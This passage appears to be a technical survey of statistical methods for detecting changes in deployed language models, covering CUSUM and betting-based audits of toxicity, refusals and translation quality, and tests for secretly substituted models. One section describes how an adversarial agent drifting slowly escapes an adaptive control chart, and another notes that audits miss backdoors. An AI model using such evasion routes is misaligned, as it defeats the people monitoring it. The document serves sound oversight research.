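Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested five detectors, including these three, on conversations with language models whose weights stayed fixed. In the main experiment, the questions became harder at scheduled turns. This was a change in the inputs, not behavioural drift as defined earlier, but it meant the detectors could be tested on a change whose timing was known.

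Each conversation had 100 turns and required the model to keep track of something, such as a budget or the stock in several warehouses. Every turn reported new events and asked a question with an exact answer. GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B each had 30 conversations:

- 12 stationary controls, half easy and half hard throughout;
- 6 that became harder at turns 34 and 68;
- 6 that became harder at turn 51;
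- 6 that became harder at turn 34 and easy again at turn 67.

Three signals were available at every turn for all three models. Accuracy measured whether the answer was right, and efficiency combined that result with the number of tokens used. Logical coherence was based on another language model's estimate of how often consecutive reasoning steps contradicted each other. Of the three, only coherence could work in a deployed system without an answer key.

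Şenol ran each conversation in two ways, giving the model either the full history, including its own earlier answers, or a correct summary of the current state. With the full history, accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20. Even in the easy stationary conversations, it fell to 10–14%, compared with 82–86% with the summary.

Coherence barely reflected this collapse. For GPT-4o-mini, it fell only from 0.54 to 0.47, while the similarity between repeated answers rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Şenol suggests that a model can reason consistently from a wrong record of the situation. A monitor for falling coherence or less consistent wording would have given little warning.

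### The replay with permuted streams

Şenol also replayed results from an earlier experiment on 48 mathematics problems, each revealed over several turns. Keeping the model's own replies in the context had reduced the success rate from 90% to 69% for GPT-4o-mini and from 35% to 6% for Mistral-7B. A smaller drop for Llama-4 Scout was not statistically significant. For the replay, Şenol arranged completed sessions into streams in which the first 48 sessions left out the model's earlier replies and later sessions included them.

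Şenol set the detectors' thresholds on 2,000 randomly permuted streams at a family-wise error rate of 0.05, then checked them on 2,000 others in case they had fit chance features of the first set. With 2,000 streams, the standard error of a 5% false-alarm rate is about half a percentage point. But no configuration detected the switch in more than 6.7% of streams, barely above the permitted false-alarm rate.

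### A baseline recorded during the decline

In the 100-turn conversations with full history, accuracy was already falling when the monitor started recording its baseline. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy averaged 61% over turns 1–5, 25% over turns 6–20 and about 9% afterwards, so a baseline from the first 30 turns would have a mean of about 26%.

A CUSUM with k = 0.5 would then miss almost every drop in accuracy. Relative to this baseline, each wrong answer adds only 0.09 to the sum for decreases, and each right answer subtracts 2.2. The sum would need nearly 60 consecutive wrong answers to reach 5, compared with seven for a baseline of 61%.

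The stationary conversations, which Şenol used to measure false alarms, were collapsing too. As a result, most configurations had no accuracy threshold that kept the false-alarm rate at 5%. The other signals detected at most 11% of the scheduled changes within 33 turns.

A better baseline would come from outside the conversation being monitored. An auditor checking whether a provider has changed a model could compare turn 40 of new conversations with turn 40 of earlier ones on the same tasks. The baseline would then include the usual decline over a long conversation. To detect the decline itself, the monitor could resend the same question in a fresh context with a verified summary and compare the answers. This would require an extra request and a reliable record of the task.

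### Thresholds that did not carry over

The conversations with verified summaries avoided the early collapse, so they were a fairer test of the detectors. Şenol developed the detection rules on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to the other two models:

| Rule and outcome | Llama-3 70B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM on accuracy: changes detected within 33 turns | 6 of 18 | 1 of 18 |
| Threshold on coherence: alarms in conversations with a change | 11 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
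| Threshold on coherence: alarms in stationary conversations | 6 of 12 | 3 of 12 |

For Llama, the coherence rule raised alarms almost as often in stationary conversations as in those with a change (one-sided Fisher's exact test, p = 0.41). For Gemma, the p-value is about 0.0006, so coherence carried information about the change. But the rule raised false alarms in a quarter of stationary conversations, far above the 5% target.

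A threshold depends on a score's usual level, how much it varies and how strongly neighbouring values are related, all of which can differ between models. Standardising each stream corrects only for the first two. In a later analysis, Şenol standardised individual scores against the first 30 turns of the same conversation. The accuracy CUSUM detected 14 of 18 changes for Llama but raised alarms in 3 of 12 stationary conversations, compared with none of 12 for GPT-4o-mini. The coherence CUSUM raised few false alarms but detected only 5 of 18 changes each for GPT-4o-mini and Llama, and 8 of 18 for Gemma.

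Part of the improvement came from removing a delay in the original monitor. That monitor averaged scores over 20 turns and ignored the first 20 averages, so it could not raise an alarm before turn 40, six turns after the first scheduled change.

Setting new thresholds for each model requires many stationary conversations. If 12 such conversations produce no alarms, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 5% at the same confidence level takes at least 59 stationary conversations without an alarm.

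ADWIN never raised an alarm because, according to Şenol, the implementation left out the variance term of its bound. Omitting the whole term would lower the bound and make ADWIN more sensitive, so the error was probably a missing σ² within the term. For 100 right-or-wrong scores with 80% accuracy, split in half, and a permitted error rate of 5%, the correct bound is about 0.55. Without σ², it is about 1.04, which is more than two averages between 0 and 1 can differ. Even the correct bound is far above the scheduled accuracy drops of 0.1 to 0.3, which may explain why correcting ADWIN did not change Şenol's conclusions.

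A simple test on artificial streams with a large change would have revealed the bug, which calibration on unchanged data alone can't do.

### How much one conversation can show

Some of the missed changes were simply too small to detect in a single conversation. Şenol derives the smallest drop in accuracy that a window of W turns can reliably reveal when the monitor averages m conversations. If accuracy is p₀ before the change and p₁ after it, a single test with 5% false positives and 80% power requires:

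p₀ − p₁ ≥ (1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / √(mW)

For 80% accuracy and a 20-turn window, the smallest detectable drop is 24 percentage points with one conversation, 10 with six and 5 with 18. Correcting for 67 successive looks at the data raises these figures to 38, 15 and 9 points. In simulations of the actual detectors, a drop had to be about 50 points with one conversation, or about 20 with six, to be detected within 33 turns 80% of the time.

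Pooling conversations is therefore a practical remedy for a provider with a lot of traffic. In Şenol's data, a CUSUM on averages of six conversations detected the scheduled change in all three scenarios for both Llama and Gemma. But it raised an alarm in one of Gemma's two stationary groups, and there were too few such groups to estimate a false-alarm rate. Pooling also delays any help for the first users affected and can hide a fault that occurs in only a few conversations.

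### What permutation removes

Şenol's replay permuted whole sessions on separate problems, which is reasonable if the sessions are exchangeable. Turns within one conversation usually are not exchangeable, and shuffling them breaks up their correlation, as it does with hourly API responses. If a model records the wrong stock level at turn 12, it may answer the next ten questions incorrectly, but streams of shuffled turns contain almost none of these long runs of errors.

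Suppose answers come in blocks of ten, and each block is entirely right with probability 0.8 and otherwise entirely wrong. After shuffling, the answers are roughly independent, and a 20-turn window contains 12 or fewer right answers only about 3% of the time. In the original stream, a window that covers two whole blocks contains 12 or fewer right answers whenever either block is wrong, which happens 1 − 0.8² = 36% of the time. A monitor with a 3% false-positive rate on shuffled data would have a 36% rate on real conversations.

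*The CHEWMA Chart*, a 2025 paper on monitoring the climate around historical objects, notes that CUSUM and EWMA charts are particularly sensitive to dependence between successive values because they accumulate past values. Averaging the scores before applying a CUSUM adds more dependence. In Şenol's main monitor, successive averages shared 19 of their 20 turns, so the textbook run length of 465 does not apply to it.

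Block resampling keeps consecutive turns together. The blocks must be longer than a typical run of related errors, but a 100-turn conversation contains only five blocks of 20 turns, which can be arranged in only 120 ways. Rearranging the blocks also hides any trend across the conversation. Resampling whole conversations preserves the trend and the dependence between turns, but it requires many independent conversations from a period when the model did not change.

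### Predicting each score from the past

Another approach is to predict each score from the preceding ones and monitor the prediction errors. Xie describes the relevant change as a change in the conditional distribution of a score given the past. In a stock-tracking conversation, the prediction might use the turn number, the difficulty of the question and whether the previous answer was right. A run of wrong answers after one mistake would then be expected, but an increase in new mistakes would be evidence of change.

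If the prediction model is correct, its errors are approximately independent and an ordinary control chart can monitor them. *Mathematical and Algorithmic Advances in Machine Learning for Statistical Process Control* recommends testing the errors for remaining autocorrelation and updating the model on a rolling window. But a model fitted during a decline will predict more decline, and continual updating can make a lasting change part of the baseline.

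Zhang (1999) warns in *Comparisons of Control Charts* that a chart of prediction errors sometimes has less power to detect real changes than a chart of the original scores. If neighbouring scores have a correlation of 0.5 and each prediction uses only the previous score, the predictions soon adapt to half of any lasting shift. A shift of one standard deviation in the scores then becomes a shift of only 0.58 standard deviations in the errors, measured on the errors' own scale. A CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 takes nearly 30 observations on average to detect this smaller shift, compared with about 10 for a one-standard-deviation shift in independent data.

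### Baselines that adapt

In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) studied systems in which some change is desirable. They simulated five language-model agents that exchanged answers to 50 questions. The correct answers to ten of the questions changed over time, so the agents had to keep learning from one another. Helm and colleagues summarised the agents' answers as a single number at each step and tracked it on a Shewhart chart.

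A fixed baseline from steps 100–300 led to repeated alarms as the agents learned. An adaptive baseline, recalculated from the previous 200 steps, mostly avoided them. The researchers then made one agent give adversarial answers from step 400, with a probability that rose to 75%. The adaptive chart clearly detected the change when the rise took 10 steps. When it took 800 steps, the baseline moved with the change and the results stayed mostly within the limits, while the other agents' accuracy slowly declined.

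The researchers prove that an adaptive chart can detect a sudden, lasting shift only while its window still contains data from before the shift. With a 200-step window, the alarm probability returns to the ordinary false-positive rate 200 steps after the shift. They show that a CUSUM with a moving baseline has a similar weakness, although it can retain some evidence gathered while the shift was entering the window.

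The speed of the drift determines which charts can detect it. A rolling 200-observation baseline lags about 100 observations behind a steady drift, so a score that changes by 0.004 standard deviations per observation stays about 0.4 standard deviations from the baseline. Ignoring random error in the baseline, this drift reduces the average time to an alarm from 370 observations to about 200 for a Shewhart chart, and from 465 to about 60 for a CUSUM. A score that changes by 0.0005 standard deviations per observation moves five standard deviations over 10,000 observations, but it stays only about 0.05 from the baseline, and the CUSUM still takes about 430 observations on average to raise an alarm.

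Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can both ignore all legitimate learning and detect every adversary. Their proofs cover only charts with fixed or adaptive baselines. The proofs also assume that, without an adversary, observations are independent and come from an unchanging distribution, and the researchers admit that this assumption fails in their own simulations. They calculated each step's summary from the whole run, including later steps, so the experiment does not show how well the chart would work live.

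Running one chart with a fixed baseline alongside another with an adaptive baseline would help separate sudden changes from slow ones. An alarm from the adaptive chart suggests a recent change. If only the fixed chart raises an alarm, the system may have drifted gradually, and someone has to decide whether the new behaviour is acceptable before resetting the baseline. A system that learns continuously will need this review often. The false-alarm limit has to cover both charts combined.

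## A sequential audit for changes in toxicity and translation quality

In testing by betting, the auditor bets imaginary money that the model has changed, at odds that are fair if it has not, and treats the winnings as evidence of a change. This method limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, which a control chart's average run length does not. The limit is anytime-valid, meaning it holds no matter when the auditor checks the results or stops the test.

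### Betting on refusals

Suppose an auditor knows that a model refuses 10% of test prompts. The auditor starts with a wealth of 1. Each refusal multiplies this wealth by 2.8, and any other output multiplies it by 0.8. If the refusal rate is still 10%, the expected multiplier is:

0.10 × 2.8 + 0.90 × 0.8 = 0.28 + 0.72 = 1

Expected wealth therefore stays at 1 while the model is unchanged. Wealth grows large only when there are more refusals than a 10% rate would usually produce. Three refusals in a row at the start raise it to about 22, but an unchanged model begins this way in only 1 in 1,000 streams.

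Ville's inequality, which the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939, limits how often this kind of luck can occur. If the model is unchanged, then for any α between 0 and 1:

P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

If the model has not changed, the chance of ever raising an alarm at a wealth of 20 is therefore at most 5%. Suppose the auditor starts with a wealth of 1 and stops betting once it reaches 20. No stopping rule makes fair bets profitable on average, so the expected final wealth is at most 1. If a share p of unchanged streams reach 20, they contribute at least 20p to that average, so p is at most 1/20. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), Ville called this the theorem of gamblers' ruin, because a gambler who starts with one unit has little chance of winning a casino's entire capital.

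The true false-alarm rate is usually below 5%, because wealth tends to jump past 20 instead of landing on it, and because streams without an alarm still have positive wealth at any finite time. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows how an auditor who commits to a maximum number of observations can use this slack to lower the threshold. Monitoring beyond that number could then push the false-alarm rate above 5%.

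The odds determine which changes the auditor can detect. At a refusal rate of 20%, the logarithm of wealth grows by an average of:

0.20 × ln 2.8 + 0.80 × ln 0.8 ≈ 0.027 per output

For wealth to reach 20, its logarithm must grow by ln 20, or about 3.0, which takes about 110 outputs. Below a refusal rate of about 18%, the logarithm of wealth falls on average, so this bettor would usually miss a lasting rise to 15%. Multipliers of 2 and 0.89 are the best choice for a rate of 20% and reduce the average delay to about 67 outputs.

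Flexible stopping reduces power. If the auditor could fix the sample size in advance, an ordinary one-sided test would have 80% power with about 70 outputs. Even with the best multipliers, a bettor limited to 70 outputs would raise an alarm only about 60% of the time. *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (2026) says that e-processes often lose substantial power when the maximum sample size is fixed.

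### Learning how to bet

The refusal example requires the auditor to know the baseline rate and guess the size of the change. The audit by Richter and colleagues requires neither. It compares two models through their APIs, using a scoring function that gives each answer a number between 0 and 1. A small neural network, φ, learns how to bet on the scores. The audit repeats four steps:

1. Send a new prompt to the baseline model and the current model, and score their answers as b and b′.
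2. Multiply the wealth by 1 + φ(b) − φ(b′), using a version of φ trained only on earlier prompts.
3. Raise an alarm if the wealth has reached 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% limit.
4. Otherwise, retrain φ on all the scores so far and continue with the next prompt.

If the two models have the same distribution of scores, φ(b) and φ(b′) have the same average, so the expected multiplier is 1. This holds for any φ trained without the scores being bet on. The absolute value of the network's output must stay within a limit smaller than 1/2, which keeps the multiplier above zero. Training maximises the average of ln(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)), the rate at which wealth would have grown on past data.

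For refusals, the best bet resembles McNemar's test in that prompts on which the two models agree leave the wealth unchanged. If the baseline model refuses 10% of prompts and the current model 20%, independently of each other, the best bet multiplies the wealth by about 1.38 when only the current model refuses and by about 0.62 when only the baseline does. An auditor who already knew this bet would need about 150 prompts to reach a wealth of 20, more than twice as many as with a known baseline rate, and an auditor who had to learn the bet would need more.

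The network can also detect changes that leave the mean score the same. Suppose every answer used to have a toxicity score of 0.1, but now one in ten scores 1 and the rest score 0. The mean is still 0.1, so a test of means would not detect the change, but φ could learn to bet on the extreme scores.

Richter and colleagues define an e-process as having an expected value of at most 1 at every fixed time. This definition is too weak, because Ville's inequality requires the bound to hold at every stopping time. For example, a process that equals 20 at one randomly chosen step out of 20 and zero at the others has an expected value of 1 at every step, yet it always reaches 20. The wealth in their audit satisfies the stronger condition, so the 5% limit still applies.

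### Allowing small changes

To allow changes within a chosen tolerance, ε, Richter and colleagues divide the multiplier by exp(ε) at each prompt. They measure the distance between two score distributions as the largest average difference, E[φ(b) − φ(b′)], that any permitted network can find. The null hypothesis is that this distance is at most ε. The expected multiplier is then:

(1 + E[φ(b) − φ(b′)]) / exp(ε) ≤ (1 + ε) / exp(ε) ≤ 1

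The last step uses the inequality exp(ε) ≥ 1 + ε. The false-positive guarantee therefore covers every change within the tolerance.

Richter and colleagues also claim that some permitted bet will make wealth grow whenever the distance exceeds ε. This is true when ε is zero, but not in general. In the example where refusals rise from 10% to 20%, the distance is just under 0.10 if the network's output can approach 1/2. But the best bet increases the logarithm of wealth by only 0.020 per prompt, because losses reduce the logarithm more than equal gains increase it. A tolerance of 0.05 subtracts 0.05 per prompt, so wealth shrinks and the audit has little chance of detecting the change, even though it is nearly twice the tolerance. Smaller bets reduce the losses faster than the gains, which solves the problem when there is no tolerance, but otherwise the gains must also exceed the fixed amount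 subtracted at every prompt.

Choosing ε is difficult in practice. Richter and colleagues suggest using the distance produced by an acceptable change, such as different sampling settings. But their distance estimates for two altered models were still rising when the prompt dataset ran out. Their method averages betting results from early and late in a test, so the estimate probably reflects how fast wealth can grow more than the theoretical distance. That could make ε too small, and the audit would then flag changes the team meant to allow.

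### Toxicity and translation results

The toxicity experiments used prompts from the public dataset RealToxicityPrompts and scores from Perspective API, which estimates the share of readers who would find a text toxic. Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three open models (Llama 3 8B, Gemma 1.1 7B and Mistral 7B) on 50,000 unsafe answers each to remove their safety training, and saved ten versions of each model along the way. With no tolerance, 2,000 prompts and a 5% false-positive limit, the audit detected even the Llama versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time.

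The tolerance experiments tested whether training on unrelated tasks had made Llama more toxic. Five versions trained on random groups of tasks all had higher average toxicity than the original. The most toxic version was trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences. Surprisingly, it scored higher than a Llama model deliberately trained to refuse less.

The translation audit used BLEU scores, which measure how closely a translation's wording matches a reference translation. Richter and colleagues set the tolerance to the estimated effect of adding examples to the prompt, then compared Llama with Aya-23, a multilingual model.

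| Comparison | Tolerance | Runs | Prompts per run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B and its versions without safety training | 0 | 48 per version | 2,000 | Almost 80% detected for the closest versions |
| Llama 3 8B and five versions trained on other tasks | 0.0038 | 24 per version | 4,000 | All detected |
| Translation: Llama 3 8B and Aya-23 8B | 0.0072 | 32 | Up to 2,000 | Nearly all detected after 100 prompts |
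| Translation: Llama 3 70B and Aya-23 35B | 0.0604 | 10 | Up to 600 | None detected |

In the smaller pair, the average BLEU score was 0.168 for Llama and 0.297 for Aya. Adding examples raised Llama's score only to 0.177. In the larger pair, adding examples raised Llama's score from 0.079 to 0.121, almost as high as Aya's 0.123. The lack of alarms for the larger pair makes sense, since replacing the model changed the score about as much as adding examples, which the auditor had chosen to allow.

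The audit also doesn't show whether a change is good or bad. Aya translated better than Llama, and the audit still raised an alarm. Some of the difference may not reflect translation skill, because Llama sometimes misread the instructions or added English text to its answers. An auditor has to inspect the outputs after an alarm, as with the formatting change that made GPT-4's code appear to get worse.

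The audit can easily miss rare faults. Richter and colleagues say they did not design it to detect changes such as backdoors, which alter a model's behaviour only in response to specific triggers that ordinary prompts may never contain.

### What 24 runs can show

To measure false alarms, Richter and colleagues compared each of the three original models with itself, using different random seeds. They ran each comparison 24 times with up to 4,000 prompts and report a false-positive rate below 5% for all three, which means at most one false alarm per model. With so few runs, the true rates could still be above 5%. The 95% upper confidence bound is 11.7% for a model with no false alarms and 18% for a model with one.

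They also compared each of the ten altered Llama versions with itself. One version produced two false alarms in 24 runs, and the other nine produced none. Two false alarms in 240 runs is stronger evidence, implying a true false-alarm rate below about 2.6% if the runs are independent and share the same rate. The proof matters more for the guarantee than these experiments do, since they mainly help reveal programming mistakes.

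In two cases in the tolerance experiments, the audit raised three alarms in 24 runs for a model whose estimated distance was within the tolerance. The paper gives the probability of this as at most 8.6%, but that is the chance of exactly three false alarms at a 5% rate. The chance of three or more is 11.6%. Some of these alarms may also have been correct, since the true distance may have exceeded the tolerance even though the estimate did not.

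Another experiment compared the audit with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rerun after every 25 prompts on all the data collected so far. The audit raised one false alarm in 72 runs and the repeated test raised four. This difference is too small to show that the audit is better (p ≈ 0.37). The repeated test raised surprisingly few false alarms for up to 160 tests per run. In the simulation by Ackerman and colleagues, 81 overlapping tests caused a false alarm in 23% of streams. The rate was probably lower here because both samples were responses to the same prompts. A prompt that invites toxic language raises both scores, so the two distributions differ less than those of independent samples would.

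### When the old model is gone

The audit sends each prompt to both the baseline model and the current one. The provider or anyone with a copy of an open model can do this. An outside auditor of a closed model usually can't, because the provider may have removed the old version. The auditor then has only a stored sample of the old version's answers.

A stored sample works if the auditor uses each answer only once. For example, the auditor could save the baseline's answers to 4,000 random prompts, later send those prompts to the current model in random order, and run the audit on the pairs of answers. The guarantee holds until the saved answers run out.

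Reusing a small baseline sample causes false alarms. If the true refusal rate is 10%, a sample of 100 answers has six or fewer refusals about 12% of the time. Suppose an auditor sees six refusals and therefore bets against a baseline rate of 6%. With the best bet, the auditor's wealth would reach 20 after about 250 new outputs, even if the model hasn't changed. Collecting more outputs would make this false alarm more certain.

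One solution is to bet against the highest plausible baseline rate. The auditor can split the 5% error budget equally between a confidence limit for the baseline and the bet, which raises the alarm threshold to 40. With 10 refusals in 100 stored answers, the upper limit is 17.6%, and detecting a rise to 20% takes nearly 2,000 new outputs. With 190 refusals in 1,900 stored answers, the limit falls to about 11.4%, and detection takes about 120 outputs.

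Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, ran into this problem with a fixed-sample test. Their system, IRIS, prompts models for short random strings, such as 16 random bits. Each model fails to be random in its own way, so a classifier can recognise answers that are unusual for the advertised model. The researchers simulated services that secretly sent 30% of requests to a different model. With 80 answers per test, IRIS had an average power of 85% on the 218 of 272 model pairs that it could distinguish well enough.

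IRIS's false-positive rate on those pairs averaged 1.7% but reached 56% on the worst pair, so a test with a low average rate can still be very unreliable for a few models. In 22 pairs, the baseline sample contained no unusual answers, and the test treated their true frequency as zero. An exact test that used an upper confidence limit instead of this estimate reduced the average false-positive rate to 0.65% and the worst to 39%, but it also lowered power to 78%.

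### Dependence between outputs

The proof by Richter and colleagues assumes that the scores are independent draws. It also treats the current wealth as independent of the next multiplier, which is not quite right because φ was trained on the same scores that determined the wealth. The proof needs only the weaker condition given in *Betting on Bets* (2026), that each multiplier's expected value, given everything observed so far, is at most 1.

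In the refusal example, this means the chance of a refusal must never exceed 10%, whatever the previous outputs were. Correlated outputs can break this condition. If outputs came in identical pairs, as might happen with two requests in one conversation, the expected multiplier for each pair would be:

0.10 × 2.8² + 0.90 × 0.8² = 1.36

Expected wealth would then grow by 36% per pair with no change in the refusal rate.

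Daily cycles also break the false-alarm guarantee. Suppose an unchanged model refuses 15% of prompts by day and 5% by night, for an average of 10%. The expected multiplier is 1.1 for a daytime output and 0.9 for a night-time one. If the auditor starts in the morning and sends one prompt an hour, expected wealth reaches 1.1¹², or about 3.1, by evening. The limit on the false-alarm rate then rises from 5% to about 16%, and with more prompts per hour it soon becomes too high to be useful.

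Querying both models simultaneously removes much of this problem. If busy servers make both models refuse more often, the two averages rise together and the expected multiplier stays at 1. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, note that this kind of two-sample test can remain valid while the distributions drift, as long as they stay equal. A stored sample lacks this protection because the auditor collected it under different conditions.

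The order of the prompts can matter too. A new model might be more toxic on politics and less toxic on sport, with the same overall distribution of scores. If all the political prompts come first, φ can learn to bet on the difference and raise an alarm, but random ordering prevents this.

### Changes that come late

The bettor in the refusal example loses money steadily while the model is unchanged. At a refusal rate of 10%, the logarithm of wealth falls by an average of 0.098 per output, so after 500 outputs it is about −49. If the rate then rises to 20%, the bettor has to recover all those losses before reaching 20:

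(49 + 3) / 0.0274 ≈ 1,900 outputs

Poorly chosen odds cause part of the delay. With the multipliers of 2 and 0.89, the bettor loses less before the change and gains more after it, which cuts the delay to about 480. A strategy that adjusts its bets can limit losses further. *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting* (2021) uses one whose wealth never falls below 1/n after n outputs. After 500 outputs, its wealth is at least 0.002, whereas the original bettor typically has about 6 × 10⁻²².

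The network that Richter and colleagues use also learns to place small bets while the models behave alike. But it trains on all past scores, so after a late change most of its training data come from before the change, and it may be slow to learn the new pattern.

Another approach is to divide the starting capital among many bettors, each of whom starts betting at a different output. If the bettor who starts at output t receives 1/(t(t + 1)), the shares add up to 1. Their total wealth is an e-process, so raising an alarm when it reaches 20 still gives at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. The bettor who starts at output 501 receives about 1/250,000 and would need about 560 outputs to bring the total to 20 alone. The actual delay is shorter because bettors who start at around the same time also win.

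As Shin and colleagues explain, the delay under this scheme typically grows with the logarithm of the time before the change. Their e-detectors avoid any growth by providing new money all the time. In one version, a new bettor arrives with a wealth of 1 before every output. If Lₙ is the multiplier for output n, the total wealth is:

Mₙ = Lₙ × (Mₙ₋₁ + 1)

This is the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure. The monitor raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold, such as 10,000. Because the bets are fair, the bettors' expected total at the alarm can't exceed the expected amount they brought, which is one unit per output. The total is at least 10,000 when an alarm occurs, so the average run length is at least 10,000 outputs.

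This limit can be exact. If no one ever places a bet, every multiplier is 1 and the total counts the outputs, so the alarm comes at output 10,000. A total of 20 is therefore much weaker evidence here than in Ville's inequality. An alarm threshold of 20 would guarantee an average run length of only 20 outputs.

The table gives approximate delays in detecting a rise from 10% to 20% with the original multipliers of 2.8 and 0.8. The last two columns count only the bettor who starts right after the change, so the real delays would be shorter.

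| Outputs before the change | One bettor, alarm at 20 | Capital spread over start times, alarm at 20 | E-detector, alarm at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | 135 | 340 |
| 500 | 1,900 | 560 | 340 |
| 5,000 | 18,000 | 730 | 340 |
| 50,000 | 180,000 | 900 | 340 |
| **Guarantee if nothing changes** | At most a 5% chance of ever raising an alarm | At most a 5% chance of ever raising an alarm | Average run length of at least 10,000 outputs |

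A second version of the e-detector follows only the richest bettor and replaces Mₙ₋₁ + 1 with the larger of Mₙ₋₁ and 1. When the multipliers are likelihood ratios, the logarithm of this version is the CUSUM from the previous section. At the same threshold, the first version always raises an alarm at least as early as the second, because the bettors' total wealth can't be less than the richest bettor's. Shin and colleagues recommend the first version when there isn't enough past data to calculate a lower threshold for the CUSUM version.

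Unlike a standard control chart, an e-detector can work without a model of how the scores vary. Shin and colleagues demonstrated this on the points difference in each Cleveland Cavaliers basketball game. They assumed only that no game's difference would exceed 80 points and that the average was at most −1 before any improvement. The e-detector, set to run for an average of at least 1,000 games before a false alarm, raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team.

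### A comparison with Wald's test

Sequential testing is much older than e-processes. Abraham Wald published the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) in 1945. It compares two specific hypotheses, such as refusal rates of 10% and 20%, by tracking the likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely the data are under the second than the first. With these rates, each refusal multiplies the ratio by 2 and any other output multiplies it by about 0.89. These are the same multipliers as in the best bet for a 20% rate.

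The main difference is that the SPRT can also end with the conclusion that nothing has changed. With a 5% false-positive rate and a 10% chance of missing the change, Wald's approximate thresholds are 18 for an alarm and 0.105 for concluding that the rate is still 10%. Stopping early saves queries in a one-off audit, but a monitor that has stopped can't detect a later change.

Zhang and colleagues compared an SPRT with a betting test on 2,000 simulated streams of up to 200 answers, setting a 5% false-positive limit for each test. On unchanged streams, the SPRT raised 47 false alarms (2.35%) and the betting test raised 9 (0.45%), a difference too large to be chance. Stopping at 200 answers may partly explain the betting test's low rate, since some false alarms would have come later. Cautious betting may also have contributed. A rate so far below 5% is not necessarily an advantage, because a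 lower threshold might have detected changes sooner.

The betting test still detected large changes quickly. When 30% of answers came from a model of a different size in the same family, the test raised an alarm after an average of 28 answers, compared with 68 for an unrelated model. It detected both changes in over 99% of streams. When all the answers came from the substitute model, the averages fell to about 8 and 17. But when the only difference was a slightly changed temperature setting, the test raised an alarm in fewer than 1% of streams.

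These simulations choose the model for each answer independently. In another experiment with the fixed-sample test, Zhang and colleagues sent runs of consecutive requests to the same model, as a real service might. Power fell from 100% to 77% when the runs averaged 16 requests. The false-positive rate stayed the same, but only because the simulation assumed that an honest service gives independent answers.

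IRIS fixes the number of queries in advance. Zhang and colleagues argue that this lets a client know the price of an audit and challenge the plan before the audit starts. An auditor can keep these advantages and possibly stop sooner by running a betting test with the planned number of queries as a maximum.

### Several behaviours at once

An auditor monitoring toxicity, refusals and translation quality can run an e-process for each. The average of several e-processes is also an e-process, no matter how they depend on one another, because the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values. An auditor who tracks 14 behaviours and raises an alarm when the average reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

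A Bonferroni correction would instead require the wealth for a single behaviour to reach 14 × 20 = 280. If any behaviour's wealth reaches 280, the average across all 14 is at least 20, so the averaged alarm never takes longer than the Bonferroni alarm and may be faster when several behaviours change. However, the Bonferroni alarm identifies which behaviour changed. With the original refusal bettor, raising the threshold from 20 to 280 delays detection of a doubled refusal rate by about 96 outputs.

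Multiplying the e-processes would accumulate evidence much faster, but this is valid only under stronger conditions, such as independence between the behaviours. Two scores for the same answer are rarely independent. If they always agreed, multiplying the e-processes would count the same evidence twice, as with the identical pairs of outputs, and expected wealth would grow by 36% per answer even if the model had not changed.

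According to Shin and colleagues, averaging also works for e-detectors. An auditor can average bets suited to changes of different sizes instead of guessing the size in advance.

Richter and colleagues suggest giving all the scores to a single network, which could detect changes in how the behaviours relate to one another. For instance, a model's refusals might become more toxic while its overall refusal rate and toxicity scores stay the same. This version has one tolerance for all the behaviours combined, so a team that wants to allow larger changes in translation quality than in toxicity has to run separate audits. Richter and colleagues recommend a Bonferroni correction for these.

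## Many checks with short histories: empirical Bayes baselines

An auditor who monitors hundreds of behaviours can rarely collect a long baseline for each one. Running each of 200 refusal checks 20 times already takes 4,000 requests, yet 20 runs give only a rough estimate of a check's refusal rate. Empirical Bayes methods estimate a prior distribution from many related checks or past periods, then use it to judge each check. This can supplement each short baseline with information from the others, as long as the checks are comparable.

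### Treating an estimate as the truth

Suppose a monitor averages a score over 100 baseline outputs and compares each new batch of 100 with that average as if it were the model's true mean. This ignores chance variation in the baseline, which doubles the variance of the difference. The usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors is therefore only 1.96/√2, or 1.39, true standard errors, and an unchanged model exceeds it about 17% of the time instead of 5%.

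This 17% is an average over possible baselines. If the baseline is exact, the false-positive rate is 5%. If it is off by two standard errors, as about one baseline in 20 is, 52% of later checks raise a false alarm. Nearly all these alarms point in the same direction, so they look like a real, lasting change.

A two-sample test accounts for the baseline's variance, so a single check has the intended 5% false-positive rate. But a sequential test that treats a slightly wrong baseline as exact will eventually raise a false alarm, as in the earlier example of six refusals in 100.

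Control charts have the same weakness. Gandy and Kvaløy (2011), in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, studied a one-sided CUSUM with an average run length of 100 when the baseline mean is known. Even with 1,000 past observations, errors in the estimated mean substantially changed the run length. With 100 past observations, the estimate is typically off by 0.1 standard deviations. The approximation used earlier for control charts then gives an average run length of about 64 if the estimate is too low and 162 if it is too high.

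Those two run lengths average 113, which is above the target even though one of the charts is much worse than intended. Lowering the alarm threshold to bring the average back to 100 would therefore make the bad chart even worse. Gandy and Kvaløy instead set the threshold so that about 90% of baselines give a run length of at least 100. They use the bootstrap, which estimates sampling error by drawing new samples from the existing data:

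1. Estimate the baseline from the past observations.
2. Draw many artificial baselines of the same size from that estimate.
3. Calculate how much each artificial baseline's error changes the threshold needed for a run length of 100.
4. Raise the real threshold enough to cover 90% of those errors.

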